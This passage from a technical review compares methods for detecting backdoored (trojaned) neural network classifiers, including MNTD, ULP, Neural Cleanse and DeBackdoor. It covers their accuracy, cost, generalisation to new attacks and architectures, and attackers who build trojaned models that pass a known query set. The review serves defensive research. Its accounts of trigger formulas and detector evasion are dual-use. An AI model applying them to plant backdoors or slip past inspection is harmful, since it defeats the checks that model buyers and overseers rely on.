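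| Voice commands, blended | 0.83 | 0.97 | ≤ 0.50 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Electricity records, patch | 0.56 | – | 0.57 | ≤ 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Electricity records, blended | 0.93 | – | ≤ 0.50 | ≤ 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, added words | 0.88 | – | 0.96 | – | 0.89 |

MNTD has the highest AUC everywhere except on film reviews. Dashes mark combinations where a method does not apply. For example, Neural Cleanse cannot be used on electricity records or film reviews because they have only two classes.

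MNTD's advantage over the baselines is less clear than it looks. Of the baselines, only Neural Cleanse was designed to judge whole models. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signature screen training sets, and STRIP screens inputs, so Xu and colleagues had to convert these three methods' results into a score for the model. For Spectral Signature and STRIP they averaged the scores of all the training examples, which can easily hide a small number of suspicious ones. They say it would be unfair to conclude from this that those methods do not work. They also had to write their own versions of every baseline but Neural Cleanse, because no code was available. MNTD also learned from 2,048 trojaned models for each task, with triggers from the same two families as those in the test, while the baselines had none to learn from.

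Neural Cleanse is the fairest comparison. It reached 0.97 without any shadow models on voice commands with blended triggers, but was close to guessing on CIFAR-10.

Kolouri and colleagues also report a large advantage over what they call "Neural-Cleanse", a modified version of the original method. It searches for a trigger separately for every pair of source and target classes, is given the trigger's size in advance, and scores the model by the pair that was easiest to attack. Its AUC was 0.94 on digits, 0.59 on CIFAR-10 and 0.74 on VGG-like road-sign models. Searching by pairs was reasonable, since their trojans affected only one source class. In figures that Popovic and colleagues compiled, largely from an earlier paper, the original Neural Cleanse detected 90% of patch-trojaned CIFAR-10 models when the trigger worked on every class and 7% when it worked on one. Scoring by the easiest pair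 is more questionable. The original method compares labels within a single model, so a model that is easy to fool in general does not look suspicious. The modified version makes no such comparison, so a clean model with one vulnerable pair among its 90 can score like a trojaned one.

A newer comparison favours searching each model separately. Popovic and colleagues used 2,000 models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a NeurIPS competition. They included small digit classifiers and vision transformers, and their triggers were patches or blended patterns. DeBackdoor, which searches each model for a trigger, outperformed MNTD, Neural Cleanse, AEVA, B3D and all 39 competition entries. Its AUC was 0.9 for patches on digits and 1.0 for every other combination of task and trigger. Some of the digit patches measured 10 × 10 pixels in a 28 × 28 image, which is large enough to redraw a digit, so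 the search could find "triggers" for clean models too. The digit 8 was a frequent false target because other digits are easy to turn into an 8.

Popovic and colleagues attribute MNTD's weaker result to a mismatch between its shadow models and the challenge models. DeBackdoor relies instead on a list of trigger families, which in this test included both families the organisers used.

### Preparation time and the break-even point

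The two approaches spend their time differently. A defender who uses tuned queries does nearly all the work before the first model arrives, while one who searches for triggers does it again for each model. If preparation takes P seconds, testing a model with tuned queries takes q seconds and searching it takes c seconds, tuned queries are faster overall after

N = P / (c − q) models

Xu and colleagues timed these methods on digit classifiers, using one graphics card. MNTD took 49,277 seconds (about 14 hours) to prepare, then 2.6 milliseconds to check each model. Neural Cleanse took 57.2 seconds per model, so MNTD takes less time overall once there are more than about 860 models to check. STRIP took 738.5 seconds per model, which lowers the break-even point to about 67 models.

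The 14 hours exclude the 512 models that Xu and colleagues trained for validation. Including them raises the break-even point to about 970 models. Xu and colleagues also report good results with only 128 clean and 128 trojaned shadow models. Preparation would then take 53 minutes and MNTD would be faster overall after 56 models, but it would lose some accuracy.

The number of classes matters even more, because Neural Cleanse repeats its search for each label. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured 231 seconds per model for digits, 383 seconds for CIFAR-10, 4,383 seconds for the 43 classes of road signs and more than 24 hours for the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet. Search time grows even faster when the search covers pairs of classes. On road signs, Kolouri and colleagues needed about 30 minutes per model for their modified baseline and 20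 milliseconds for ULP, which is about 90,000 times faster. Shadow models for these tasks also take longer to train than digit classifiers, so the break-even point may not fall as quickly as the search times rise.

All 860 models must also perform the same task. If a marketplace had 1,000 submissions spread over 100 tasks, each as easy as classifying digits, MNTD would need 100 rounds of preparation, or nearly 1,400 hours, while Neural Cleanse would finish in 16 hours. Tuned queries suit someone who receives many models for the same task, such as a company that buys one type of classifier from many suppliers or retests its classifier after every update.

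A defender with only black-box access cannot use Neural Cleanse, though, so MNTD should then be compared with a search by queries. DeBackdoor took 16 seconds per label to search digit classifiers for patches and 14 seconds for blended triggers, or about five minutes to search all ten labels for both. On those times MNTD breaks even at around 165 models, although Popovic and colleagues used a different graphics card. When the model belongs to somebody else, the price of queries may matter more than time. If a graphics card rents for a dollar an hour, preparing MNTD for digits costs about $14. Searching one model for patches takes 3.2 million queries, so MNTD is cheaper from the first model unless the API charges less than about $4 per million queries.

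### Detectors that use other inputs

Several newer detectors for image classifiers work without tuning a query set or searching for a trigger. *Attack To Defend* (Fares and Nandakumar, 2024) uses adversarial examples, which are images with small changes calculated to make a classifier fail. Berta and colleagues use a small pool of reference models, and Yu and colleagues use no inputs.

| Method | Inputs sent to the model under test | Access needed | Models to train first | Compared with MNTD or ULP |
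|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fares and Nandakumar | At least 100 adversarial images, plus the originals | Top label | 1 clean | Both |
| Berta and colleagues | Test images, or 100 images made by inverting the model | Logits, and weights for inversion | 14 clean, 14 trojaned | Neither |
| Yu and colleagues | None | Weights of the last layer | 160 clean, 864 trojaned | Neither |

Fares and Nandakumar start from the idea that trojaned models are easier to fool than clean ones. The defender trains one reference model on a small clean dataset and makes adversarial examples just strong enough to fool it almost every time. The same images then go to the model under test, whose score is the share of its accuracy that it loses:

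score = (accuracy on originals − accuracy on adversarial images) / accuracy on originals

A model that drops from 90% to 18% scores 0.8, and one that drops from 90% to 45% scores 0.5. A threshold between 0.6 and 0.7 worked on all the datasets tested. With white-box access, the defender can attack the model under test directly, as the *Supplementary Material for Attack To Defend* (2024) describes.

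Fares and Nandakumar offer some evidence that trojaned models are more fragile, though no one has proved that they must be. They recorded which 10,000 neurons changed most when they added the trigger to an image, and which 10,000 changed most under an adversarial attack. The two groups overlapped more in trojaned models than in clean ones, perhaps because the attack used a path that the trojan had created. But clean models can be fragile for other reasons. Their clean models for each dataset shared one training recipe, so false alarms might be more common in a marketplace where training recipes vary.

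Fares and Nandakumar also retested MNTD and ULP and got much worse results than the original papers reported. On patch and blended triggers across digits, CIFAR-10 and road signs, MNTD classified 54% to 69% of models correctly and ULP 54% to 77%, compared with 87% to 99.6% for their own method. The digit models followed the design used by Xu and colleagues, for which MNTD had an AUC of almost 1. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because accuracy, unlike AUC, depends on the threshold, and a badly placed threshold can make an excellent detector no more accurate than guessing. Poor training of the shadow models or the detector could have the same effect. Anyone who wants to use MNTD should first check it on models they know to be clean or trojaned.

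Berta and colleagues study trojans triggered by a whole category of natural images from outside the task, rather than by an added pattern. For example, they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to give one of its ten labels to every image from an unrelated group of classes. In their scenario, a consumer protection authority acts as a "mystery shopper" and orders a model from a training service. The authority supplies the data and knows the training recipe, so it can train its own clean and trojaned versions and check which the delivered model resembles. This requires far more information than MNTD's defender has, but it reduces the pool from thousands of models to 28.

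Berta and colleagues make some of their inputs by inverting the delivered model. An optimiser searches for internal features that activate a class strongly while differing as much as possible from those of a real example of that class, and a small generator network then produces an image with those features. If the model has a hidden category, such images should tend to resemble it. This is a form of tuning, but it is done on the model under test and so needs that model's weights. Berta and colleagues recommend these inputs in their summary, but in their main tests on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, plain test images did at least as well. With the models trained to resist adversarial examples, test images separated all 28 CIFAR-10 classifiers correctly, while inverted images left two errors.

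Trigger search had a mixed record on trojans like these. K-Arm, a successor to Neural Cleanse that looks for small triggers, performed at or near chance in five of Berta and colleagues' six main tests, as one would expect when there is no small trigger to find. However, Popovic and colleagues report that DeBackdoor caught every trojaned model, with no false alarms, in a test where the trigger was a natural feature, such as a green meadow behind a ram. They also found that, for some other complex trojans, training had created simpler triggers as a by-product, and a search can succeed by finding one of those.

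The method of Yu and colleagues is the fastest, at about one millisecond per model on an ordinary processor. Training a model to send triggered inputs to a target label usually requires changing that label's weights or bias in the last layer, for instance by making them larger. Yu and colleagues calculate up to 62 statistics of these numbers for each class and compare the result with the average for clean models. On 1,200 trojaned and 210 clean models, the best version caught 97.2% of the trojaned ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones. Neural Cleanse caught 45% and wrongly flagged 14% on the same models, though it made no errors on the digit classifiers, whose trojans all used simple patches. A defender who holds the weights may therefore have little reason to send queries. However, the one-millisecond figure excludes the work of training 1,024 models, most of them trojaned, and using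 them to choose the statistics and thresholds. The method therefore also depends on examples of known attacks.

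## Do queries tuned on known attacks recognise new ones?

A detector that learns from known attacks is useful only if it also catches attacks that were missing from its examples. Tuned queries can fail here by overfitting, which means fitting details of the examples that do not hold more generally. There are three things they can overfit to:

- The particular shadow models. Separately trained networks differ in countless accidental ways, and a query can exploit accidents that happen to be more common among the trojaned ones.
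- The attacks in those models. If every trigger in training is a small square, the queries may expose small squares and miss everything else.
- The architecture and training data. A detector that has only seen small networks trained on few images may mistake the normal outputs of a larger, better-trained network for signs of a trojan.

MNTD could easily overfit to its shadow models. With ten CIFAR-10 queries, it adjusts 30,720 pixel values to fit 4,096 shadow models with one label each, or 7.5 adjustable values per label. The defender can easily detect this overfitting by testing the detector on shadow models kept out of the training, such as the 512 validation models that Xu and colleagues used. But those models have the same kinds of trojan and the same architecture as the training models, so a good result on them is no evidence that the detector works on new attacks or architectures.

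### Jumbo learning

To keep the queries from overfitting to one attack, Xu and colleagues put many attacks into the shadow models. In what they call jumbo learning, a program draws a new attack at random for each trojaned shadow model. On images, all of these attacks add the trigger with the same formula:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · ((1 − a) · t + a · x)

The mask m is 1 for pixels the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere, t is the trigger's pattern, and a is its transparency. Suppose a pixel inside the mask has a brightness of 0.2 and the pattern's value there is 1. With a = 0, the trigger replaces the pixel's value with 1. With a = 0.9, the value only rises to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. The formula therefore covers both patches, which have a small mask and no transparency, and blended triggers, which have a mask over the whole image and high transparency.

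| Setting | How the program draws it for digits and CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Mask | 80% of the time a square from 2 × 2 to 5 × 5 pixels in a random place, otherwise the whole image |
| Pattern | A random value from 0 to 1 for each pixel |
| Transparency of a square | 0 a quarter of the time, otherwise 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Transparency over the whole image | 0.8 to 0.95 |
| Target label | Any class, all equally likely |
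| Poisoned share of the data | 5% to 50% |

The trigger lasts 0.05 to 0.2 seconds in voice commands and one to five hours in electricity records. In film reviews, it is a random phrase of one or two words.

Only a fifth of the trojaned shadow models for images have an opaque patch, the standard kind of trigger, and three in five have a partly transparent one. Every patch in the main tests, however, was opaque. Xu and colleagues also made sure that no shadow model had exactly the same attack settings as a model under test. So even MNTD's main results required the queries to generalise a little.

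However, every attack in the family has a single target label and a trigger with a fixed pattern. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that future trojans may not fit the formula. They suggest that the defender extend the family when such trojans appear, but the defender can only do this after learning about them.

### Training on clean models only

The version of MNTD that Xu and colleagues trained on clean shadow models alone cannot overfit to known attacks. Its objective is to minimise

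½ × (size of the detector's weights) + (1/ν) × average of max(0, ρ − score) − ρ

Here ρ is a threshold that the clean models should score above, and ν is a constant that sets the penalty when they do not. The final −ρ means that a higher threshold lowers the total. The first term stops the detector from reaching a high threshold just by scaling up its weights. A new model that scores well below the clean ones is suspicious.

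The results depended heavily on the task. This version failed as badly on film reviews as it did on blended triggers on digits. Its AUC was 0.64 for patches and 0.74 for blended triggers on CIFAR-10, 0.86 to 0.87 on voice commands, and 0.9998 for blended triggers on electricity records. This objective favours queries that clean models answer consistently, but it does not reward queries that trojaned models answer differently, so a trojaned model may answer them in the same way as a clean one.

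### The original tests on new attacks

Xu and colleagues tested the full version of MNTD on several kinds of trojan that jumbo learning does not produce. They also tried training the shadow models on different images. The table shows the AUC. With familiar triggers, the AUC was 1.00 on digits. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.92 for patches and 0.95 for blended triggers.

| What differed from the shadow models | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
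|---|---|---|
| Trigger shape (five larger shapes) | 0.97 to 1.00 | 0.89 to 0.98 |
| Trigger of one pixel in each corner | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| A different target label for each class | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Trojan added by altering a finished model | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Latent trojan | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Images used for training, patch triggers | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Images used for training, blended triggers | 1.00 | 0.94 |

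The five shapes included an apple, a heart and a watermark, all filled with random pixels. They cover many more pixels than the largest square in training, which covers 25. A latent trojan is inactive in the model the attacker releases and becomes active when a user adapts the model to their own task.

Several of the new attacks on CIFAR-10 were easier to detect than the familiar patches. The same was true of film reviews, where the AUC was 0.94 for a trigger with "yes" at the beginning and "oh" at the end, compared with 0.89 for the random phrases in the main test. Some of the new attacks may be easier to detect because they affect the model more. For example, the trojans added to finished CIFAR-10 models had triggers of 8 × 8 pixels.

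The version trained on clean models did much worse on most of these attacks. It could not detect trojans added to finished models, and it detected latent ones on digits (AUC 0.99) but not on CIFAR-10. When each class had a different target label, its AUC was 0.97 on digits and 0.70 on CIFAR-10. Examples of patches therefore helped MNTD recognise other kinds of trojan.

Substitute data reduced detection performance the most. Xu and colleagues replaced CIFAR-10 with ten hand-picked classes from Tiny-ImageNet, using rockets for aeroplanes and camels for horses because Tiny-ImageNet had neither. The shadow models then classified only 34% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the AUC for patches fell from 0.92 to 0.83. Replacing the handwritten digits with another collection of handwritten digits made almost no difference.

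MNTD was tested on new architectures using dog-versus-cat classifiers in six designs. For each design, MNTD was trained on 32 clean and 32 trojaned shadow models of each of the other five, then tested on the design left out. The AUC ranged from 0.81 for ResNet-18 to 0.90 for DenseNet-121. Each test used only 16 clean and 16 trojaned models, which gives an AUC of this size a standard error of roughly 0.07, so the differences between designs could be due to chance.

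Four of the six designs had a close relative in the training set, such as ResNet-50 for ResNet-18. This doesn't seem to have made the test too easy, since MNTD did no worse on the two designs without a relative, MobileNet and GoogLeNet (0.88 and 0.86). All of these trojans came from the jumbo family, so the test did not combine a new architecture with a new attack.

None of the triggers in ULP's main tests had been used to tune the queries. For road signs and Tiny-ImageNet, Kolouri and colleagues also used different pairs of source and target classes for tuning and testing, so the queries could not succeed by detecting a pair seen in tuning, such as stop signs misclassified as speed limits.

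Kolouri and colleagues also tested ULP on road-sign classifiers with random numbers of layers and units, 600 similar to VGG and 400 similar to ResNet. Queries tuned on one fixed architecture still worked on random variants of it. Queries tuned on one type also worked on the other, but somewhat less well, and Kolouri and colleagues recommend tuning on the same type of network as the one being tested.

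The AUC fell surprisingly far when the trigger size changed. Five queries tuned on 7 × 7 triggers reached an AUC of 0.83 on 5 × 5 ones, and five tuned on 5 × 5 triggers reached 0.80 on 7 × 7 ones. With 5 × 5 triggers in both training and testing, five queries had reached 0.88 on VGG-like models and 0.96 on ResNet-like models. The queries seem to have overfitted to the single trigger size used in the shadow models. Jumbo learning draws the size at random, which may be why MNTD still worked on much larger triggers.

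### How new were these attacks?

Most of the attacks in these tests are close to the training family. The new shapes change only the mask m in the formula. Using a different target label for each class changes what the trigger does, and altering a finished model changes how the attacker inserts the trojan, but both still use a small patch as the trigger. ULP's unseen triggers are the same size as its training triggers and come from the same set of 20. In both papers, the method's developers also chose the attacks. The latent trojans are the best evidence among these tests, because other researchers published that attack after Xu and colleagues first proposed MNTD.

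A harder test would use triggers that the formula cannot describe. For example, WaNet slightly warps the whole image, and BppAttack reduces the number of colours. Both changes depend on the image, so no fixed pattern t can produce them.

Tuned queries might still detect such trojans. Popovic and colleagues found simpler by-product triggers in complex trojans, including WaNet and LIRA, which also gives every image its own trigger. These simpler triggers work on any image, so queries that resemble many ordinary triggers might activate the trojans. But DeBackdoor found them by running a new search on each model, and ten fixed queries are much less likely to find a particular trigger.

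An early test on varying triggers was discouraging. In *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020), MNTD's average score was about 67 for trojans with a fixed trigger and between 0.5 and 3 for three kinds with varying triggers. These are raw scores, not AUCs, so a score of 3 could still be suspicious if clean models usually score below zero. The drop shows that these trojans are less conspicuous, but not that MNTD misses them.

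### Independent tests

The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) concluded from the original papers that MNTD seemed to work on unfamiliar architectures and that ULP seemed to generalise well across both architectures and attacks. Tests by other groups have mostly been less favourable.

One exception comes from malware detection, where the researchers behind *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) ran MNTD on an existing attack that neither they nor Xu and colleagues had designed. They trained 2,304 clean shadow models and 2,304 trojaned with random triggers, then tested MNTD on 128 clean and 128 trojaned models. They concluded that the attack left a conspicuous trace. This supports jumbo learning, since training on random triggers was enough to expose a carefully chosen one, and on a type of data that Xu and colleagues had not tried.

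Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2020) ran a much broader test in *Odyssey*. They built a public collection of 3,460 models, about half of them trojaned, that classify digits, clothing or CIFAR-10 photographs. The collection has 47 trigger patterns, and its trojans use one target label, a different one for each class, or a mixture. The CIFAR-10 models come in four architectures. Edraki and colleagues also tested both methods on models from the TrojAI programme and on the Tiny-ImageNet models from the ULP paper. The table gives the percentage of models that each method classified correctly. Guessing would score about 50%.

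| Models under test | ULP | MNTD |
|---|---|---|
| *Odyssey*, CIFAR-10 | 68.6 | 64.2 (black box), 92.5 (white box) |
| CIFAR-10, colour filters as triggers | 62.9 | 61.4 |
| CIFAR-10, noise added during training | 60.9 | 71.9 |
| TrojAI, round 0 | 62.5 | 65.1 |
| TrojAI, round 1 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| TrojAI, round 2 | 54.0 | 49.0 |
| TrojAI, round 3 | 53.4 | 46.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet models from the ULP paper | 96.5 | 53.4 |

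The last row confirms the original ULP result, for which Kolouri and colleagues reported 95.8% accuracy. ULP works on the models its developers built, but it was never far above chance on other people's.

For the CIFAR-10 models in *Odyssey*, the comparison used 80% for training and the rest for testing. The attacks in the test set had therefore also appeared in training, so overfitting to known attacks cannot explain why ULP did so badly. Edraki and colleagues blame the mixture of architectures. ULP's simple detector may have made this worse, because it uses the same weighted sum of outputs for every architecture.

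Edraki and colleagues used MNTD as a "whitebox" detector to make the comparison fair, and they report that its accuracy dropped to 64.2% in its original black-box mode. The higher accuracy apparently comes from training on models in the collection, and the lower one from training on separate shadow models, as a real defender would have to do. If so, MNTD can learn to recognise this range of trojans from good examples, but a defender's own shadow models are not good enough for this.

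Colour filters are the clearest case of a new kind of trigger, since they change the whole image instead of adding a pattern. MNTD's score fell to 61.4% on them. ULP's fell by only about six points, but it started lower.

TrojAI's models differ from those in the original papers in other ways too. In round 2, the classifiers have between 5 and 25 classes, so their response vectors differ in length. The original papers do not cover this case, and a poor result here is not evidence of overfitting. In round 3, the training also made the models resistant to adversarial examples. Edraki and colleagues were promoting their own detector, which did much better in most of these tests but also reached only 61% in round 3.

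These figures are all accuracies, so a badly placed threshold could explain some of the failures.

### When the models under test have had different training

In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) examined MNTD's threshold by rerunning the original code, and again found a good AUC. But the code sets the threshold at the median score of the models under test, which a defender with only one model to check does not have. The median also makes sense only if half of the models are trojaned. In a marketplace where 1% are trojaned, it would still flag half of the submissions.

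Qiu and colleagues therefore used the median score of the shadow models as the threshold. Accuracy fell to between 49.8% and 52.5%, no better than guessing. The scores of the models under test were on a different scale from those of the shadow models. For one digit detector, the median was −4.7 for the shadow models and about 16 for both the patch-trojaned and the clean models under test, so the detector seems to have flagged nearly everything. The same problem might explain why Fares and Nandakumar measured such low accuracy for MNTD on digits.

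A defender could correct for a constant shift in the scores by setting the threshold on a few full-quality models known to be clean. But Qiu and colleagues found that the scores also rise with the amount of training, which can change the ranking of the models. In the original code, the CIFAR-10 models under test are trained for four passes over their images. When Qiu and colleagues trained the clean ones for eight passes, the AUC for patches dropped to almost 0.5. Training the trojaned models for only one pass reduced the AUC for blended triggers to about 0.65.

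The original settings may have hidden this. A shadow model is trained on 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 1,000 images, for 100 passes, and a model under test on 25,000 images for four passes. Both therefore process 100,000 images, which in batches of 100 makes 1,000 weight updates. The models under test are more accurate because their images are more varied. A detector tuned on these shadow models has no examples of clean models trained for more updates.

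The effect was strongest with a larger network, VGG11. After 50 passes through the full training set, or 25,000 updates, clean and trojaned models got almost the same scores, and the AUC was 0.43. When the clean models had 100 passes and the trojaned ones still had 50, the AUC fell to 0.13, so in 87% of pairs the clean model was scored as more suspicious than the trojaned one. The extra training barely changed the clean models' accuracy, from 80.0% to 80.7%, but raised their median score from 47 to 83.

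Training the clean models for longer than the trojaned ones is a reasonable test, because suppliers in a real marketplace would train for different lengths of time. A detector that mistakes long training for a trojan would be useless there. Unequal training also doesn't explain the AUC of 0.43, which came from models trained equally, although the architecture had changed as well. None of these tests included an attacker trying to fool the detector.

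Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of architecture more directly, using road-sign classifiers with patch triggers. MNTD and ULP had AUCs of 0.92 to 0.98 on a simple convolutional network that had been in their training set, but only 0.47 to 0.54 on MobileNetV2, which had not. When plotted, the response vectors from different architectures formed separate groups, even though all the models had received the same queries. A model with a new architecture can thus produce a response vector unlike any the detector was trained on.

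These results are much worse than the 0.81 to 0.90 that Xu and colleagues reported for new architectures on dogs and cats. One possible reason is that the earlier experiment used five architectures in training and the later one used no more than three. A query tuned on five architectures cannot depend as heavily on the characteristics of any one of them. But the tasks also differed, with two classes in the earlier experiment and 43 in the later one, so comparing them cannot show whether the number of architectures explains the gap.

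Newer and larger benchmarks do not always include these methods. Yu and colleagues tested their detector on more than 5,000 trojaned models with 20 types of trigger, including several that alter the whole image. They criticised detectors that depend on known attacks for generalising poorly, but did not compare their own detector with MNTD or ULP.

### Adding shadow models and varying them

Several remedies exist, but each addresses only some kinds of overfitting. The most obvious is to train more shadow models. When Xu and colleagues went beyond 128 clean and 128 trojaned shadow models, MNTD's AUC kept rising for patches on digits and CIFAR-10. With more models, accidental differences matter less and the random attacks cover their range more densely. But adding a thousand models with square patches provides no information about warped images, and adding a thousand small networks provides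 none about ResNets.

Random dropout in ULP gets more variety out of the defender's existing shadow models. A query that depends on a few particular units stops working whenever dropout turns them off. ULP's smoothness penalty restricts the queries themselves, so optimisation is less likely to keep an isolated bright pixel that happens to help with one shadow model. Kolouri and colleagues do not report results without these two measures, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

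ArcGen, the detector that Yang and colleagues propose, is a remedy for overfitting to architecture. It adds a small network, called the alignment layers, between the response vector and the detector. The purpose of this network is to turn the responses of different architectures into features that look alike. Training works towards this in three ways:

1. A second classifier tries to guess a shadow model's architecture from its features, while the queries and the alignment layers change to make it fail.
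2. Every fifth pass through the shadow models, training also pulls together the features of models that have the same trojan but different architectures.
3. Setting random weights in the shadow models to zero imitates architectures that are not in the training set. This is similar to the dropout in ULP, but affects single connections instead of whole units.

The queries still have to separate clean models from trojaned ones, so the features cannot become identical. Yang and colleagues report that ArcGen improved detection on unseen architectures by up to 42.5%, in an evaluation with 16,896 models. Preparation takes more compute, because the defender has to train the same trojans in several architectures. The method also guarantees nothing about a new architecture, because training can only align the architectures it includes.

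### Producing all the queries from one generator

Kahana and colleagues, whose tasks did not include trojan detection, addressed overfitting by changing only the queries. On their clothing task, random locations did better than directly tuned ones. For the photograph classifiers, the random queries were synthetic images of overlapping shapes. These look nothing like photographs but also have edges and regions, and they did about as well as tuned queries. Similar images would be a useful baseline for trojan detection too.

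ProbeGen, a shared linear generator, outperformed direct tuning in every task tested. With 64 queries, it raised accuracy at identifying stored digits from 87.3% to 98.0%. On the harder of the two collections of photograph classifiers, Kendall's τ rose from 0.885 to 0.933.

Kahana and colleagues then changed the generator one part at a time and measured overfitting as the gap between performance on the training models and on new ones. The gap was largest without a generator. A generator with non-linear steps between its layers reduced it, and the purely linear one reduced it further. Performance on new models improved in the same order. Non-linear steps give most neural networks their power, but here the extra power only helped the queries fit the training models more closely.

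However, linearity cannot be the whole explanation. A stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear function, G(z) = Az + b, where z is a query's list of 32 numbers. If there are at most 32 queries and the matrix A can take any values, this generator can produce any set of images, because each list can select its own column of A, and that column holds the image. With ten queries, the defender would then have as much freedom as if they tuned the pixels directly.

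The remaining restriction comes from two other features. ProbeGen's image generator uses convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the image, restricting A to images with some local structure. Training a stack of linear layers by gradient descent also tends to favour simple solutions, according to earlier work that Kahana and colleagues cite. In their experiments, results were consistently worse when they replaced the convolutional layers with fully connected ones, which allow A more freedom.

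ProbeGen might reduce overfitting in trojan detection too, as the joint objective stays the same and only the source of the queries changes. But its generator favours broader structure, which could remove the small trigger-like patterns that Xu and colleagues suspect make tuned queries work. ULP also penalises fine detail and still detects triggers of 5 × 5 pixels, which makes this somewhat less of a concern. Even if the generator did help, it would mainly prevent overfitting to the particular shadow models, and would not provide information about attacks or architectures that those models lack.

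## Does detection hold when trojans are built to look clean?

The makers of most of the trojaned models described so far did not consider the detector, but a real attacker might. If the query set is fixed, an attacker who has a copy can build a model that passes the test.

This is possible because the detector classifies a model using only its response vector. With ten query images, a model passes if its outputs on those ten look clean, however it behaves on other images. None of the ten needs to contain the trigger, so passing barely interferes with the trojan.

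The one-number example from earlier shows this. A query at x = 1.56 exposed a trojan that began above 1. If the trojan begins above 2 instead, the trojaned model f(x) = 0.2x + max(0, x − 2) returns 0.31 at that query, as the clean model does. A query at 2.6 would expose this trojan, with an output of 1.12 instead of 0.52, but an attacker who expected that query could have started the trojan at 3.

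### Attackers who know the queries and the detector

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD against an attacker who knew everything about it, including the tuned queries and the detector's weights. Trojaned models built with this knowledge always evaded detection, and their accuracy on clean inputs and attack success rate hardly fell.

Kolouri and colleagues gave an attacker the same access to ULP and got the same result. They were not surprised, and they point out that such full access is often impractical. A company might well be able to keep its queries private if it tunes them itself and stores them on its own servers, but probably not if it shares them with other defenders or sells them as part of a product.

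Kolouri and colleagues also found that the responses to the ten queries still clearly separated clean, ordinary trojaned and disguised models, even though the disguised models had got past the detector. Kolouri and colleagues concluded that a more complex detector, or more varied shadow models, could make ULP harder to fool.

That conclusion is optimistic. Their plot shows the responses in a "discriminant subspace", whose directions are chosen because they separate the groups. Finding those directions requires knowing which models are disguised, and a defender has no labelled examples of an attacker's disguised models. An attacker who knew about the improved detector could also prepare for it. Kolouri and colleagues left the hardening of ULP to future work.

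### MNTD-robust

Xu and colleagues responded by making part of the test unpredictable. In their variant, MNTD-robust, the defender takes these steps for each inspection:

1. Draw the detector's weights at random from a normal distribution and leave them unchanged.
2. Tune the queries on the shadow models for that particular detector.
3. Send the queries to the model under test and score its responses with the same detector.

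The defender minimises the same loss as in plain MNTD, but over the queries X alone, with the weights θ fixed. A detector with random weights combines a model's outputs arbitrarily, but the defender can still tune the queries so that this combination is higher for trojaned models than for clean ones. The worked example likewise changed only the query. Each new draw of weights leads to different queries, so an attacker who knows the whole method still does not know the weights or queries used in a given inspection.

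To test this, Xu and colleagues used trojaned models that could pass one random draw and inspected them with another. The table gives the AUC.

| Task and trigger | Plain MNTD, ordinary trojans | MNTD-robust, ordinary trojans | MNTD-robust, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, patch | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.885 |
| Digits, blended | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.819 |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 0.920 | 0.970 | 0.948 |
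| CIFAR-10, blended | 0.955 | 0.844 | 0.756 |
| Voice commands, patch | 0.999 | 0.966 | 0.889 |
| Voice commands, blended | 0.998 | 0.919 | 0.905 |
| Electricity records, patch | 0.981 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Electricity records, blended | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.888 |
| Film reviews, added words | 0.892 | 0.968 | 0.948 |
| Average | 0.971 | 0.962 | 0.890 |

On ordinary trojans, the random detector's average AUC is only about one point below the trained detector's, and it beats the trained one on three of the nine tasks, so most of the useful information must come from the queries. The informed attacker lowers the average by another seven points, which means a disguise made for one draw partly carries over to others. This is unsurprising, since both sets of queries have to separate much the same kinds of models. The worst result is an AUC of 0.756, for blended triggers on CIFAR-10, which means that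 a disguised model scores lower than a clean one in about a quarter of pairs.

Xu and colleagues write that detection even improved under attack in some cases. But in the table, MNTD-robust does no better under attack than on ordinary trojans for any task. Perhaps they were comparing MNTD-robust under attack with plain MNTD on ordinary trojans, which had a lower AUC for CIFAR-10 patches and film reviews.

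### What has to stay secret

MNTD-robust relies on the attacker not knowing the random weights, or the queries tuned to them, when building the model. A marketplace can easily ensure this by drawing the weights only after sellers submit their finished models. But a seller who may resubmit rejected models learns a little from each verdict, which is a reason not to use the same weights for long.

The test is harder to keep secret with an API, because the queries go to the provider's own servers. A provider who keeps them has part of the test, so the defender needs a new one for the next inspection. Even a new test does not help if the provider spots the strange-looking queries as they arrive and answers them with another model.

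Drawing new weights also takes time because the queries have to be tuned again, although the shadow models can be reused. If retuning takes about as long as joint training did for digits (125 seconds), drawing new weights for every model makes MNTD-robust slower than Neural Cleanse. Xu and colleagues suggest using one draw for a batch of models. This restores the speed advantage, but it relies on nobody learning the weights before the batch is finished.

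### The Trojan Detection Challenge

In these tests the same people designed the defence and the attack, and a more determined attacker might have done better. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2022 NeurIPS competition, had different people design the attacks and the defences. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) report in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* that 70 teams made 1,210 submissions. Three of the researchers behind MNTD were among the organisers, so a faulty reimplementation is less likely to explain MNTD's results here than in some other retests.

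The organisers trained 8,000 models and made the trojaned ones harder to detect than usual. They used 3,000 for the detection track, half of them trojaned, and divided these equally into training, validation and test sets. The models classified digits, road signs or photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes), and the triggers were patches or blended patterns. Another 4,000, all trojaned, were for two tracks where teams had to identify either the target label or the trigger's location and shape. The last 1,000 were digit classifiers for a final round.

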